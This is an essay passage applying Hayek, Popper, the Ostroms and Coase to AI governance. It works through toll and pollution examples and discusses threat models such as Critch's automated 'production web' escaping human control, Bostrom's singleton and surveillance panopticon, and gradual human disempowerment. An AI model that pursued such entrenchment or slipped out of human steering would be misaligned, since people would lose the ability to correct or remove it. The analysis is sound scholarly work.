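Hayek accepted general rules but rejected specific commands to people in a market, which he called "interference". He held that such commands create disorder and can never be just. A general rule, in his sense, must not depend on any particular purpose and must apply to an unknown number of people and cases.

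A critical essay in Cato Unbound (2009), an online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that made and grown orders do not differ in principle. A shopping street supports the objection, because each shopkeeper planned her own shop but nobody planned the street. The order is made or grown depending on whether one considers a single shop or the whole street. If the objection is right, a council bylaw is one more deliberate act among thousands, and nobody can reject a reform simply because somebody designed it. However, designers still differ in how much detail they try to fix, and most of what Hayek said about knowledge needs only that difference of degree.

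### Two roads and a toll

Hayek wanted inducements that would lead people to do desirable things "without anyone having to tell them what to do". A textbook example from traffic economics shows what an inducement can achieve and how much its designer has to know.

In a simple example, a thousand cars drive into a town every morning, by either a motorway or a bridge. The motorway always takes an hour. The time the bridge takes depends on the share of cars using it: half an hour if half of them do, and a full hour if all of them do. Since the bridge never takes longer than the motorway, everybody uses it, and everybody spends an hour, just as they would if the bridge did not exist.

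Suppose a share *x* of the cars takes the bridge. Those drivers spend *x* each and the others spend 1 each, so the average cost is

*x* · *x* + (1 − *x*) · 1 = *x*² − *x* + 1.

This is lowest at *x* = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. Splitting the cars evenly would save a quarter of the time, but drivers who choose freely will not stay evenly split. Any motorway driver could save half an hour by switching to the bridge, and has no reason to care about the slight delay this causes everybody already on it.

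Now the council charges a toll on the bridge that drivers regard as equivalent to half an hour of travel. Using the bridge costs *x* + 1/2, and drivers move between the roads until both cost the same. That happens when *x* + 1/2 = 1, so half of them take the bridge and the average travel time falls to 3/4. Each driver chooses a route knowing how urgent the trip is. To achieve the same split by command, an official would have to pick five hundred drivers for the motorway without knowing which of them is a plumber on the way to a burst pipe.

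Counting the toll, however, each driver still bears a cost of 1, either as an hour on the motorway or as half an hour plus the toll. The council holds the whole gain, worth 1/4 per driver. If it shares the money equally among all drivers, each ends up with a cost of 3/4, and nobody has to rank one person's journey above another's. If it keeps the money, the drivers gain nothing and the council has a new source of income.

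The toll-setter needs no information about who the drivers are or why they travel, but does need to know:

- how quickly the bridge slows down as cars join it;
- what the journey by motorway costs;
- how much money drivers would pay to save an hour;
- whether anything outside the sum matters, such as noise for people who live beside the motorway.

Mistakes about these facts can wipe out the toll's benefit. Suppose the council believes drivers value an hour at £20 and charges £10, meant to equal half an hour. If they actually value an hour at £10, the toll feels like a full hour, the bridge empties and the average time returns to 1 hour. Leaving the toll unchanged when conditions change is a less serious mistake. If roadworks lengthen the motorway trip to 1.4 hours, a toll worth half an hour puts 90% of the cars on the bridge and gives an average of 0.95 hours. That is worse than the 0.91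 hours of the best split, which now has 70% on the bridge, but better than the 1 hour without a toll. The council can also count cars and lower the charge if the bridge is empty, which is far easier than asking a thousand people about their mornings.

Real drivers differ in wealth as well as urgency. A cleaner who is late for work may need the bridge more than anyone else and be unable to pay for it. The toll uses what drivers know about their own journeys, but only through what they are willing and able to pay.

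### What remains possible

The knowledge argument is very strong against an official who assigns routes but much weaker against a council that sets one toll. People who change a general rule need some knowledge and will make mistakes, but they can keep to rules that require few facts, watch the result and try again. Hayek could hardly have objected to this in principle, since he saw law as the way people influence a society they cannot design.

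Halting a practice is harder to judge. The residents of the town of obedient agents know first-hand what the lorries do, which is the kind of local knowledge Hayek valued, and they can agree on a ban without a common ranking of ends. The main objection to a ban is Hayek's warning that a majority frustrates discovery if it can stop a few people from experimenting. A ban stops people from finding out what a practice might have become, and nobody can list the discoveries it prevented. The residents would also not foresee all the harm their ban would do. This is a good reason to make bans narrow and easy to lift, but it is a weaker reason when the practice itself would be hard to reverse.

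Of the ways people can steer a society, removing a ruler requires the least knowledge. Voters judge what a government has done, and they can agree to dismiss it while disagreeing about nearly everything else. Hayek's arguments even support this power, because the imagined committee of nine people who direct every AI system is the single planner he feared, ignorant of local circumstances, closed to discovery and able to impose its own ranking of ends. But an elected assembly that directed everything would know no more than the committee, even though voters could dismiss it.

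### How correction could turn into direction

Hayek would probably have replied that modest powers of correction grow. One section of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* has the heading "Freedom can be preserved only by following principles and is destroyed by following expediency". In two other headings, he claims that attempts to correct the market order lead to its destruction and that the supposed necessities of policy are generally the consequences of earlier measures.

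In his 1968 lecture, Hayek explained how this might happen. A market adapts to change by altering what people earn, whether or not they deserve it. A government that protects one group from a loss pushes the adjustment on to others, who then have an equally good claim to protection. It cannot protect everybody without stopping the adjustment. In Britain, Hayek argued, trade unions kept wages fixed relative to one another, so workers did not move to where the economy needed them. Governments tried to cure the resulting unemployment by allowing inflation, which lowered real wages, and then turned to controlling incomes. In his view, each measure treated a symptom, and together they drove the country "deeper and deeper" into a planned and more rigid economy.

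The same thing could happen on the bridge. Nurses tell the council that they work odd hours and cannot avoid the toll, so the council exempts them. Traffic slows, and the council raises the toll for everyone else. Plumbers and parents of small children then ask for exemptions, with reasons as good as the nurses'. People who live beside the motorway demand a limit on cars there. After ten years the council has a list of whose journeys matter most, which is a ranking of ends that nobody proposed.

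I find this more persuasive as a warning about exemptions than as an argument against correction itself. The trouble on the bridge began when the council stopped treating drivers alike, and the council could have helped the nurses by returning the toll money to everyone in equal shares. Hayek's lecture ends with a proposal to correct the labour market of a whole country. Employers together would guarantee workers' total real wages for a year, pay each worker five-sixths of the previous wage every month, and distribute the rest according to how profits had changed in each firm and industry. He presented this as unusual and transitional, but it was still a deliberate scheme for an entire economy, and he evidently believed a society could adopt it without sliding into planning.

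Hayek also had little evidence for the slide from one correction to the next, and how often it happens is a historical question. The lecture interprets British experience, and he said that he knew of no empirical study of how flexible wages affect growth. Refusing to correct anything has dangers too, as he recognized in the case of law that favours an elite.

### The case against special laws for AI

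In its case against special laws for AI, *Law Proofing the Future* uses self-driving cars to show how much legislators would need to know. They would have to understand the sensors and software, as well as each community's roads, weather, behavior in traffic and tolerance for risk. Dickinson notes that scientists have studied moderate drinking for generations and still disagree about whether it is harmful, so he sees little hope of wise laws on generative AI, which is new. If legislators write a wrong guess into a statute, everybody still has to obey it.

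Dickinson would rely instead on existing general law. *Dark patterns*, for example, are screen designs that trick people into buying something or giving their consent. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has long had the power to act against practices likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, and it has used that power against misleading designs. Dickinson thinks no special law is necessary because the existing rule covers deception regardless of the technology.

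This works well for deception, which the law has dealt with for centuries. As a general argument, though, it would also count against courts, because a judge deciding how careful the maker of a self-driving car should have been doesn't know every road user's attitude to risk either. Courts have the advantage of seeing the facts of a real case and moving in small steps, but they usually act only after somebody has been hurt.

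Dickinson also goes further than Hayek. One of the laws he cites is an Arizona statute against distributing deep fakes, realistic fabricated images or recordings, of election candidates in the 90 days before a vote without a clear disclosure. The law is specific to a technology, but it applies to anyone and leaves people free to campaign for whatever they like, so it looks much more like a general rule than a command. Dickinson has other reasons to dislike such laws, including the influence of large technology companies on their content and the difficulty of repealing outdated ones. These reasons are serious, but they are about how legislatures behave and would hold even if legislators knew everything. He does not rule out new law entirely, but asks that it be rare, modest and general.

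The philosopher Philipp Koralus makes a related argument about AI systems and *nudges* in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*. Nudges influence people's choices without removing any option, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Koralus fears that AI could nudge everyone all the time, and that people would stop learning from their own separate attempts to find out what is true. He would rather have assistants that ask users good questions and leave the judgement to them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a leading defender of nudges, had already argued that they are inevitable, because a pension form must either enrol people by default, leave them out by default or force them to choose. Koralus replies that many choices come out the same however one words them, and that a liberal government must distinguish between what it does and what it leaves alone. He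 points out that many old cities took shape without a planner. I think Sunstein's point is stronger for an AI assistant than for a city, since the company that builds an assistant has to decide how it will answer. Users can still have a choice between assistants with different defaults.

The most important limit on the use of Hayek in AI policy is that prices do not reveal every kind of dispersed knowledge. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, by Jan Gogoll, accepts Hayek's account of knowledge and describes an insurer whose software sets prices. A data engineer adds a step that converts addresses into map locations, which brings the demographic make-up of each neighbourhood into the risk scores. The engineer sees this as a routine technical matter, and the managers, who might recognize it as unfair, do not know that the step exists. The knowledge is dispersed as Hayek described, but no price rises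 to alert anyone, because prices reflect scarcity and demand. Gogoll wants organizations to change how they interpret, share and give credit to what their members know. He does not conclude that a central authority should take over, and a distant regulator would be even less likely to know about the engineer's step.

An insurer that did this would have to pay for it, and its competitors might not. Hayek called competition "a kind of impersonal coercion" because it forces firms to copy their rivals' improvements. The same pressure falls on a firm whose rivals save money by not looking for the harm they cause.

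## The argument that competition can take control away from everyone

Pressure to match cheaper rivals can make a whole industry give up things that everyone in it values, such as decent wages or clean water. If competition can remove anything that does not help firms win, a society with no central controller may lose its collective ability to steer itself, even if nobody seizes power.

### Sacrifices that nobody wanted

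The blogger Scott Alexander made this case in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay that takes its name from a god to whom worshippers supposedly sacrificed their children in return for victory in war. One of his examples is a group of fish farms that pollute the lake they share. Suppose there are a hundred farms, and each would earn £100 a day in clean water. One farm's waste costs every farm £1 a day, and a filter that removes it costs £30 a day to run. If *k* of the other farms pollute, a farmer earns

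100 − *k* − 30 with the filter, and 100 − *k* − 1 without it.

Each participant earns £29 more by leaving its filter off, whatever the others do, so they all leave their filters off and earn nothing. If they all ran their filters, each would earn £70.

The farmers may understand what is happening and know what they want, but none of them can fix it alone. Alexander finds the same pattern in arms races, and in a garment trade where an owner who wants to pay workers more loses customers to one who pays less. He also imagines a country whose people must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who stops, objects or refuses to join in the killing. Every citizen hates these rules, but they survive without a dictator because each citizen expects the others to enforce them.

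Alexander names four things that have kept most of life from going this way. People often have more than they need to survive, which leaves room for art and kindness. Bodies have limits, and an exhausted worker produces little. Firms and politicians have to please customers, workers and voters to win. People also coordinate through laws, customs and associations. He expects technology to weaken the first three. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia must pay enough to attract pickers, but once a robot can pick coffee more cheaply, the owner no longer has to care what the pickers want.

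*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects that Alexander seems to assume completely selfish people, and suggests that 95% selfishness would change the outcome. A little goodwill protects values that take only a small sacrifice to keep, so on the lake the outcome depends on the price of the filter. Suppose a farmer values a pound that a neighbour loses at five pence of his own. His waste costs the other 99 farms £99 a day, which he counts as £4.95. That is too little to make him give up £29, but he would run a filter that cost £5.

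*Moloch and multi-level selection* summarizes another reply, in which Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that things are pretty good and the worst outcomes have not arrived. This counts against the view that competition quickly destroys everything. It is weaker evidence about a future in which machines do the work, because Alexander argues that the old restraints will stop holding.

Alexander's remedy for the lake is a government that orders the farmers to use filters. But politicians also compete, for votes and donations, so he considers a monarch who has already won every contest and can therefore look after society as a whole. Real monarchs depend on generals and officials and spend much of their time fending off rivals. A monarch with an obedient AI army would come closer to the one Alexander imagines. Alexander finds the choice between tyranny and failed coordination hard. His final hope is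 a superintelligent AI that shares human values and permanently ends all such contests. This would require far more control than the lake, where a rule about filters and an inspector would be enough.

### A web of automated firms

The AI researcher Andrew Critch applied the same reasoning to companies. His post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes scenarios in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person or machine is the cause. One involves a *production web*, a group of automated companies that supply one another with materials, buildings, electricity and robot-made goods until they need nothing from outside companies. Critch also used this scenario in later work with the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

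A web of automated firms could form in small steps. A building firm lets an AI system choose its suppliers, and the system favors those whose own systems answer in minutes. Firms that wait for a manager to decide lose orders, so they automate too or close. After some years the automated firms trade mostly with one another, and a firm that put people back in charge would lose its customers.

A sceptic can ask why an obedient firm would act against its owners. If every firm does what its shareholders want, the web of firms makes them rich, and they can spend the money on whatever they like, including the things that competition threatened. This is a good objection to the extinction story, which must also assume either that the firms stop obeying or that they do harm which no shareholder has enough reason to prevent. But the objection does not show that anyone controls the web. A shareholder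 who dislikes what it is doing can make her own firm withdraw, but the others will carry on without it, and people who own no shares cannot make any firm withdraw.

Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, one that hardly depends on which agents carry out which parts of it. He gives wars and economies as the obvious examples and grants that such processes may also bring great benefits. Hayek's market for tin fits the description, since a higher price makes people use tin more sparingly, whoever they are. Because a spontaneous order doesn't depend on any one person, it is reliable, but also hard to stop when it is harmful.

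### One decision-maker at the top

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) described an arrangement that could end such contests everywhere. A *singleton* is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. Bostrom wants a good singleton partly because it could stop arms races and prevent a state with a decisive technological lead from using that lead against everyone else. He also cites economist Robin Hanson's model, which predicts that without a singleton, rival colonists would use up the resources of space in a race to settle it.

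The idea of a singleton is broader than world government. A world dictatorship and a democratic world republic would both be singletons. Bostrom also includes a moral code that spreads because its followers favour one another, as long as it is demanding enough to coordinate the behaviour of the whole world. A singleton could contain many independent people and groups with their own aims, as a liberal state does. But its power to prevent any threat to its supremacy should trouble a liberal, since residents who wanted to replace it might count as a threat.

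Bostrom acknowledged that a singleton could be dangerous. Today a country that ruins itself can lose people to its neighbours, fall behind them and learn from them. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, and better surveillance might let it last forever. He still thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form.

Bostrom later gave a more specific reason for wanting such powers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, devastation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its *semi-anarchic default condition*. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals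 from committing crimes in secret, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

Three of his imagined cases involve failures of control:

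- *Easy nukes.* Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.
- *Safe first strike.* Whichever power attacks first escapes retaliation, so fear pushes each of them to attack.
- *Worse global warming.* Very many people each gain a little from an activity that together ruins everybody.

Another case is an accident, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet. Coordination would not help, because even people who agreed with one another would have gone ahead.

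Easy nukes call for the most drastic remedy, because a state would have to stop every would-be bomber before he acted. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI systems classify what the wearer is doing, and officials watch the recordings that look suspicious. If this cost about $140 per person a year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output. Safe first strikes call for an institution that can carry out inspections and forbid states to use the weapons. Preventing worse global warming requires states that are willing to act, but not constant surveillance or perfect enforcement, because emissions build up slowly and governments can punish polluters afterwards. Goodwill is unlikely to be enough, since Bostrom thinks a saving of perhaps less than 1% of income would tempt half the world's people to do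 the damage.

He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether the remedies are worth their dangers. He says the argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and the power to settle disputes between states where failure would mean devastation. It gives no reason to make states cooperate on anything else. People can agree on these two powers without sharing any other aim, just as the residents of the town could agree about the lorries.

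But a narrow aim can require very broad supervision. To find the one person in a million building a bomb, the tags have to record what everyone does. Bostrom also concedes that a single superpower strong enough to impose its scheme on everyone else in an emergency would be enough under his hypothesis. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, see the hypothesis as the most dramatic sign so far of where uncritical security thinking leads.

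Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable, and warns of the harm from relying too much on governance. Someone who shares his doubt may prefer to wait until a particular danger appears. Bostrom answers that a surveillance system takes years to build, while a dangerous discovery could spread within days, so governments would need to build the system in advance. He admits that even an unused system would make oppression more likely. The disagreement is hard to settle because it depends on how likely people are to invent something dangerous that does not yet exist.

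Hanson also rejects the *long reflection*, a proposal that humanity should first make itself safe and then spend perhaps thousands of years considering what it wants before doing anything irreversible. Many people's small choices add up to irreversible changes that nobody planned, so an authority trying to prevent such changes would have to regulate much of ordinary life. It would begin by preventing most experiments, even though the long reflection is meant to keep the future open. People who had grown used to the authority's protection might also never decide that the reflection was over.

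### Whether liberal freedoms depend on being needed

The computer scientist David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, offers a different reason why a liberal order might destroy itself. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with a large social impact, he argues that Western states have treated their people well for the past two or three hundred years because they needed them, and because freedom, private property and self-determination were the best way to achieve growth. He predicts that AI labour will remove these reasons, so countries that still let people take part in decisions will fall behind those that don't.

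Being needed has never been enough to secure people's freedom. Slave owners needed slaves, and North Korea, Duvenaud's own example of a state beyond its people's control, needs its farmers and soldiers. His claim is more plausible for work that is hard to supervise. Alexander draws on the historian John Moes, who wrote that ancient slave owners often paid their slaves and let them buy their freedom, because an owner cannot easily tell whether someone doing complicated work is trying. By the same reasoning, a state with an industrial economy would gain by giving freedom to its millions of engineers, clerks and inventors. But the Soviet Union maintained a large industrial and scientific economy for decades without doing so. Religious toleration, labour movements and war also shaped liberal institutions, so economic usefulness was probably one support among several. The interview does not compare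 countries in a way that would separate these causes.

If so, the forecast needs a further step, because the other supports might hold after the need for people's work has gone. Rich countries pay pensions to millions of people whose work they no longer need. But those pensioners vote, and nearly everyone who pays for their pensions hopes to receive one later. In a fully automated country, the money would come from a few owners or from the state, and neither would have the hope of a future pension as a reason to be generous.

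States that depend on oil revenue are the nearest thing to a test, because their governments can raise money with few workers and little tax from other people. The evidence is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo later followed individual countries over a longer period and found that growing reliance on natural resources did not make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. In Qatar, citizens pay no income tax and receive generous public services but cannot vote out their rulers. Foreigners have far fewer rights than citizens, even though they do most of the country's work.

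The comparison with AI is imperfect in both directions. Oil states still need soldiers, engineers and foreign allies, and most Norwegians work outside the oil industry. A government that could replace all of these people with AI would be less restrained than any oil state has been. But an oil field usually belongs to the government, while income from AI might reach many owners, who would have the means to resist an overreaching state. Oil states show that a government can keep its people comfortable without giving them power, but not that an established democracy would lose its institutions once people stopped working.

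Duvenaud also expects politics to become more bitter. If people depend on a *universal basic income*, a regular payment to everyone, the best way to get ahead may be to press the government for a larger share, and he thinks many would become something like full-time activists. Alaska, which has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, is a mild example. A formula set the amount until 2016, when the governor vetoed about half of the payment, and politicians have fought over its size ever since. Alaskans can at least vote on the question, and the state still needs them.

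Good AI advice might help people defend themselves, and Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, but he doubts that governments would allow it. Almost everyone accepts that an AI system should refuse to help a terrorist build a bomb. A government could use the same controls to stop AI systems from helping citizens organize an effective protest, while keeping unrestricted systems for itself. He expects gradual decline to end in something faster, such as a coup. On this account, a stronger central power would be part of the danger.

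### Whether anyone was steering

All of these arguments assume that people have some control to lose. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, disputed this in a 2025 essay, arguing that humanity has never steered technology. In its view, inventions appear when earlier inventions make them possible, often in several places at once, and useful ones spread whether or not anyone approves of them. If that is right, people cannot regain control of technology because they never had it, and full automation will come whatever they decide.

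History gives this view some support. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear weapons might destroy them, yet they had accumulated about 70,000 warheads by 1986. But only nine states have nuclear weapons today, partly, in Bostrom's view, because of treaties. Governments also banned the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer, although those chemicals were cheap and useful. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares technology to a door that people open by inventing something and then decide whether to walk through. Mechanize may be largely right about what gets invented but wrong about whether people have to use it.

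The history Mechanize cites also comes from a world with little global governance. Mechanize concludes from past failures that steering is hopeless, while Bostrom sees the same failures as a reason to create stronger institutions. Further study of the past will not settle this disagreement, because the institutions Bostrom has in mind have never existed.

Jedlička thinks that the pessimists' gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, overstate technology's momentum and understate people's ability to change its course. In these scenarios, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, and all feedback makes things worse. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organize, strike and vote, and some of this would slow the technology down. How people interpret events can also change them, as when customers wrongly believe that a bank is failing and ruin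 it by withdrawing their money.

The criticism is fair for the early years, when firms still need workers who can strike. It is less convincing for the later years, because the scenarios are about people losing the means they once used to resist. Jedlička names mechanisms but does not estimate their strength, and he offers his historical comparisons mainly as illustrations. Opposition also does not always amount to steering. He thinks the greatest disruptions may come from people expecting advanced AI, and a government facing riots over that prospect could respond by taking emergency powers.

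### A central controller or a common limit

The case for a controller depends on how many people can cause the harm, how easily others can see it coming, and whether anyone can repair it afterwards. Enforcing a common limit means upholding a general rule rather than issuing commands, as a controller does.

| Argument | What would have to change | Does it support a central controller? |
|---|---|---|
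| Competition that sacrifices values (Alexander) | A binding rule against the particular sacrifice, with someone to check it | Only if the aim is to end all such contests at once |
| The production web (Critch) | Limits on automated firms in every country they could move to | No, but countries would have to agree |
| Easy nukes (Bostrom) | Every state would have to stop nearly every attempt in advance | More than any other argument here, because supervision would be total |
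| Safe first strike (Bostrom) | A ban with inspections that no great power could refuse | It supports authority over states on this one subject |
| Worse global warming (Bostrom) | Penalties for polluters in nearly every country | No |
| People no longer needed (Duvenaud) | People would need some hold over the state that does not depend on their work | No, since the state is the main danger |

Even if anyone could easily build a nuclear weapon, as in Bostrom's "easy nukes" case, preventing attacks would not strictly require one world authority, since each state could monitor its own citizens. But every state would have to do so, because an attacker in the least careful state could threaten people everywhere. Bostrom compares a country that refused out of respect for privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates. Liberals would have good reason to resist that conclusion until someone showed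 them that such a dangerous technology actually existed.

Common limits have a weakness too, because each party gains by staying out while the others comply. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty protecting the ozone layer, dealt with this by restricting trade in the banned chemicals with countries that had not joined. A country that stayed out lost access to a large market, so joining became the better choice. The treaty works much like the moral code Bostrom imagined, whose followers favour one another, but it coordinates the world on only one subject. A limit on AI would be harder to maintain this way, because staying out could be worth far more than access to a market in refrigerants.

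## Ways a society could steer without a central controller

The Montreal Protocol let countries change course together on one subject without putting anyone in charge of the world. Political thinkers have described more general ways for people to stay able to steer together without a central controller, and five of these ways are the most relevant to AI.

| Way of steering | People can steer when | They lose this capacity when |
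|---|---|---|
| Removal and correction | they can peacefully dismiss rulers and reverse policies | only violence could remove the rulers or the policies |
| Mutual adjustment | many independent centres make decisions and respond to one another | one centre can overrule or absorb the rest |
| Bargaining | the people whom an action affects can make deals about it and enforce them | deals cost too much to make, or one side can break them freely |
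| Contestation | anyone subject to a power can challenge how its holder uses it | somebody can interfere in their lives unchecked, even if he never does |
| Dispersal of capability | many people have the tools to earn a living and protect themselves | a few people have those tools and no longer need anyone else |

We can test whether any of these ideas favours centralization by applying them to the imagined societies: A with its committee of nine, the version of A in which an elected assembly commands everything, and B with its millions of independent centres. A harder test is a *weakest-link harm*, which falls on everyone if any one actor fails to prevent it, such as an epidemic that starts when one laboratory among many lets a dangerous virus escape.

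### Removing rulers and reversing policies

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that political theorists should ask how people can set up a state so that they can get rid of bad rulers without violence (*The open society and its enemies revisited*, 1988). Since Plato, theorists had instead asked who should rule, and had answered with the wisest, God's representatives or the workers. Popper's earlier essay *On the Theory of Democracy*, published in Der Spiegel (1987), divides all states into those where people can remove their rulers without violence and those where they cannot. In his view, governments rule in every state, not the people themselves.

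Popper trusted elections because a government that can lose office has a strong incentive to keep people content. He did not think that majorities are usually right, and he noted that the Athenians knew a popular vote could give a leader tyrannical powers and sometimes banished a man merely as a precaution. He took a similar view of policies and favoured "piecemeal engineering", which *The Politics of Democracy*, a review from 1951, describes as attacking the greatest and most visible evils rather than fighting for some final good. A government tries a limited reform, and people who dislike the results can vote to undo it.

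A government becomes harder to dismiss when AI does its work. Popper complained that people can hardly ever hold officials to account. An AI system that assesses taxes or assigns school places would, like those officials, remain in place when the ministers left. In the town of obedient agents, residents elected new councillors, who found that they could not run the services without the old agents. So to remove a government in Popper's sense, people would also need to be able to change its systems' instructions, switch to another supplier or go back to human staff. A country could rehearse these changes, as hospitals rehearse power cuts.

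The committee in A fails Popper's test because nobody can dismiss it. B passes, since people can vote out a town council or leave a firm. But the elected assembly passes too, at least at first, because Popper held that it does not matter who rules as long as people can remove them. His test does not favour centralization, but it gives no reason to object until the rulers become hard to remove. That would probably happen soon, since an assembly that commanded every AI system would control the news voters read and the machines that counted their votes.

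The main weakness of removal is that nobody decides on many of the bad outcomes in B. If half of a town's high street stands empty, for example, residents have nobody to dismiss for it. Popper disliked proportional representation because it tends to produce coalitions, in which no party takes full responsibility and voters never get a clear chance to judge anyone. Responsibility can be far harder to assign when it is spread among millions of firms and associations.

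### Mutual adjustment among many centres

A society's many centres of decision-making could also correct one another. In *The Logic of Liberty* (1951), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi described how this works in science. Each researcher chooses a problem based on what others have found, and the others accept a result only if they can reproduce it. Polanyi contrasted this *polycentric* order with one in which a single authority directs everybody.

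The political scientist Charles Lindblom made a similar argument about government. According to the student notes in Wikisum's *Lindblom*, his book *The Intelligence of Democracy* (1965) argues that people can coordinate without a coordinator, a dominant common purpose or rules that fully settle their relations. When a city plans a tram line, for example, shopkeepers object to the roadworks and wheelchair users to the platforms, and the planners revise the scheme until enough people accept it. Social Science Works reports that Lindblom thought such a process prevents abuses of power and produces more rational and balanced policies than central direction. *Efficient self-coordination in policy networks* disputes the claim about better policies. It examines Lindblom's methods one at a time and concludes that each either brings no reliable gain or soon becomes too burdensome, though real governments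 often combine several.

The American political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom developed these ideas into a theory of *polycentric governance*, government by many independent decision centres that overlap and adjust to one another under shared rules. In an American city region, a school district, a water board, a county and a town may all serve the same street. They buy services from one another, compete for residents and take their disputes to court. McGinnis (2016), in *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, contrasts this with a *monocentric* order, where one office has the final monopoly on making, enforcing and changing the law. Society A comes close to being completely monocentric, but McGinnis finds a completely monocentric society hard to imagine, because families and religions keep some influence even under the tightest control.

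Polanyi, like Hayek, called polycentric orders spontaneous, but Vincent Ostrom thought the word left out how much deliberate work they need (*The Meaning of American Federalism*, 1991). The founders of the United States argued over the rules of their federal system at the Philadelphia Convention of 1787, and Ostrom did not believe any democratic society could emerge or maintain itself without such effort. Polycentric governance is therefore a better account of steering than Hayek's grown order, because people who notice a problem that no existing body handles can set up a new body.

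Hospitals, insurers, unions and city governments would each set rules for the AI systems they use and copy whatever worked elsewhere. McGinnis describes how such a society can become too complex for its members to understand. AI assistants could help with this, for example by telling a resident which of a dozen bodies deals with her complaint. But these bodies would be less independent than they look if they all relied on the same two models. Adjustment also takes time, and a school board that meets once a month cannot keep up with a company that changes its software every day.

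McGinnis writes that coordination failure may be the "Achilles' heel" of polycentric governance. He also finds a bias towards small changes. For example, many early supporters of Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, hoped that it would eventually cover everyone. But it cost much more than they expected, which created strong opposition to any expansion, and people who benefited from the existing programmes were reluctant to risk a complete reform. Small, concentrated groups also organize more easily than large, scattered ones, so adjustment tends to favour them. Citizens may also struggle to tell which official to blame, a problem Popper saw in coalitions.

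Both versions of A fail this test, because an elected assembly that commands everything is a single centre of control, just as a committee is. B passes only if its centres respond to one another under shared rules, because millions of people who ignored one another's complaints would not be steering anything.

### Bargaining through AI advocates

Reaching agreement among many people is difficult. Economists use the term *transaction costs* for the trouble of finding everyone involved, negotiating with them and enforcing the result. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people could settle many conflicts privately if these costs did not exist.

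A haulier might save £500 a day by sending his lorries past ten houses instead of along the main road, while the noise costs each household £80 a day, or £800 in all. If the households have a right to quiet, he would have to pay them at least £800 to drive past, so he takes the main road. If he has a right to drive past, the households can offer him £600 to stay away. He gains £100, and each household pays £60 to avoid a loss of £80. The lorries take the main road either way, but the households are £600 a day poorer in the second case. Economists call this result the *Coase theorem*. If bargaining costs nothing and the law defines everyone's rights clearly, the parties will agree on the arrangement with the greatest total benefit, whoever has the right at the start. But if arranging the deal costs each household £40 a day, they would spend £400 to secure a total gain of £300, so they do not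 bother. If the haulier has the right, the lorries then keep driving past the houses.

Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, expects AI to remove most of the costs of bargaining. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, he imagines that everybody has an AI advocate that knows their preferences and negotiates for them all the time. If a child has asthma, the parents' agent asks a higher price for letting diesel trucks into the street, and each truck's agent compares that price with the cost of another route. When a neighbour in labour has to get to hospital, the agents clear the road for free. The agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price for a factory's extra emissions. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, similarly envisions many agents, each holding private information,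 instead of one all-knowing AI.

Krier would keep the state as a "framework guarantor" that runs courts, protects basic rights and forbids catastrophic acts. He proposes that each person's agent have an equal vote on questions of community values, such as the character of a neighbourhood, so money would not decide everything. In his own example of an ugly new building, however, the agents settle the matter by price.

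That example raises the *holdout problem*. If the developer needs every homeowner's consent, any one of them can demand an absurd sum. Krier proposes a bargaining club in which each owner privately enters the lowest payment he would accept. Software turns the figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer that pays every owner the same amount. Krier argues that exaggerating cannot raise an owner's payment and may prevent the deal. This is true for most owners but not all. Suppose nine owners would accept £10,000, one would accept £20,000, and everyone is paid the highest figure entered. The nine gain nothing by asking for a little more, but the tenth sets the price and can get £5,000 more by asking for £25,000, if the developer can afford it. The club could instead make the developer commit to an offer before the owners enter their figures. Nobody would then gain by exaggerating, but a cautious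 developer might offer too little and lose a deal that would have benefited everyone.

Better software would not remove this difficulty. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a buyer and a seller keep their valuations private and cannot be sure that a deal is worthwhile, no voluntary procedure will secure every worthwhile deal without outside money. Krier also suggests taxing owners on the prices they name, so that someone who claims $10 million for his house to block a project must pay tax on $10 million. This discourages bluffing, but it is compulsory and penalizes an owner who really values his home that highly and has little cash.

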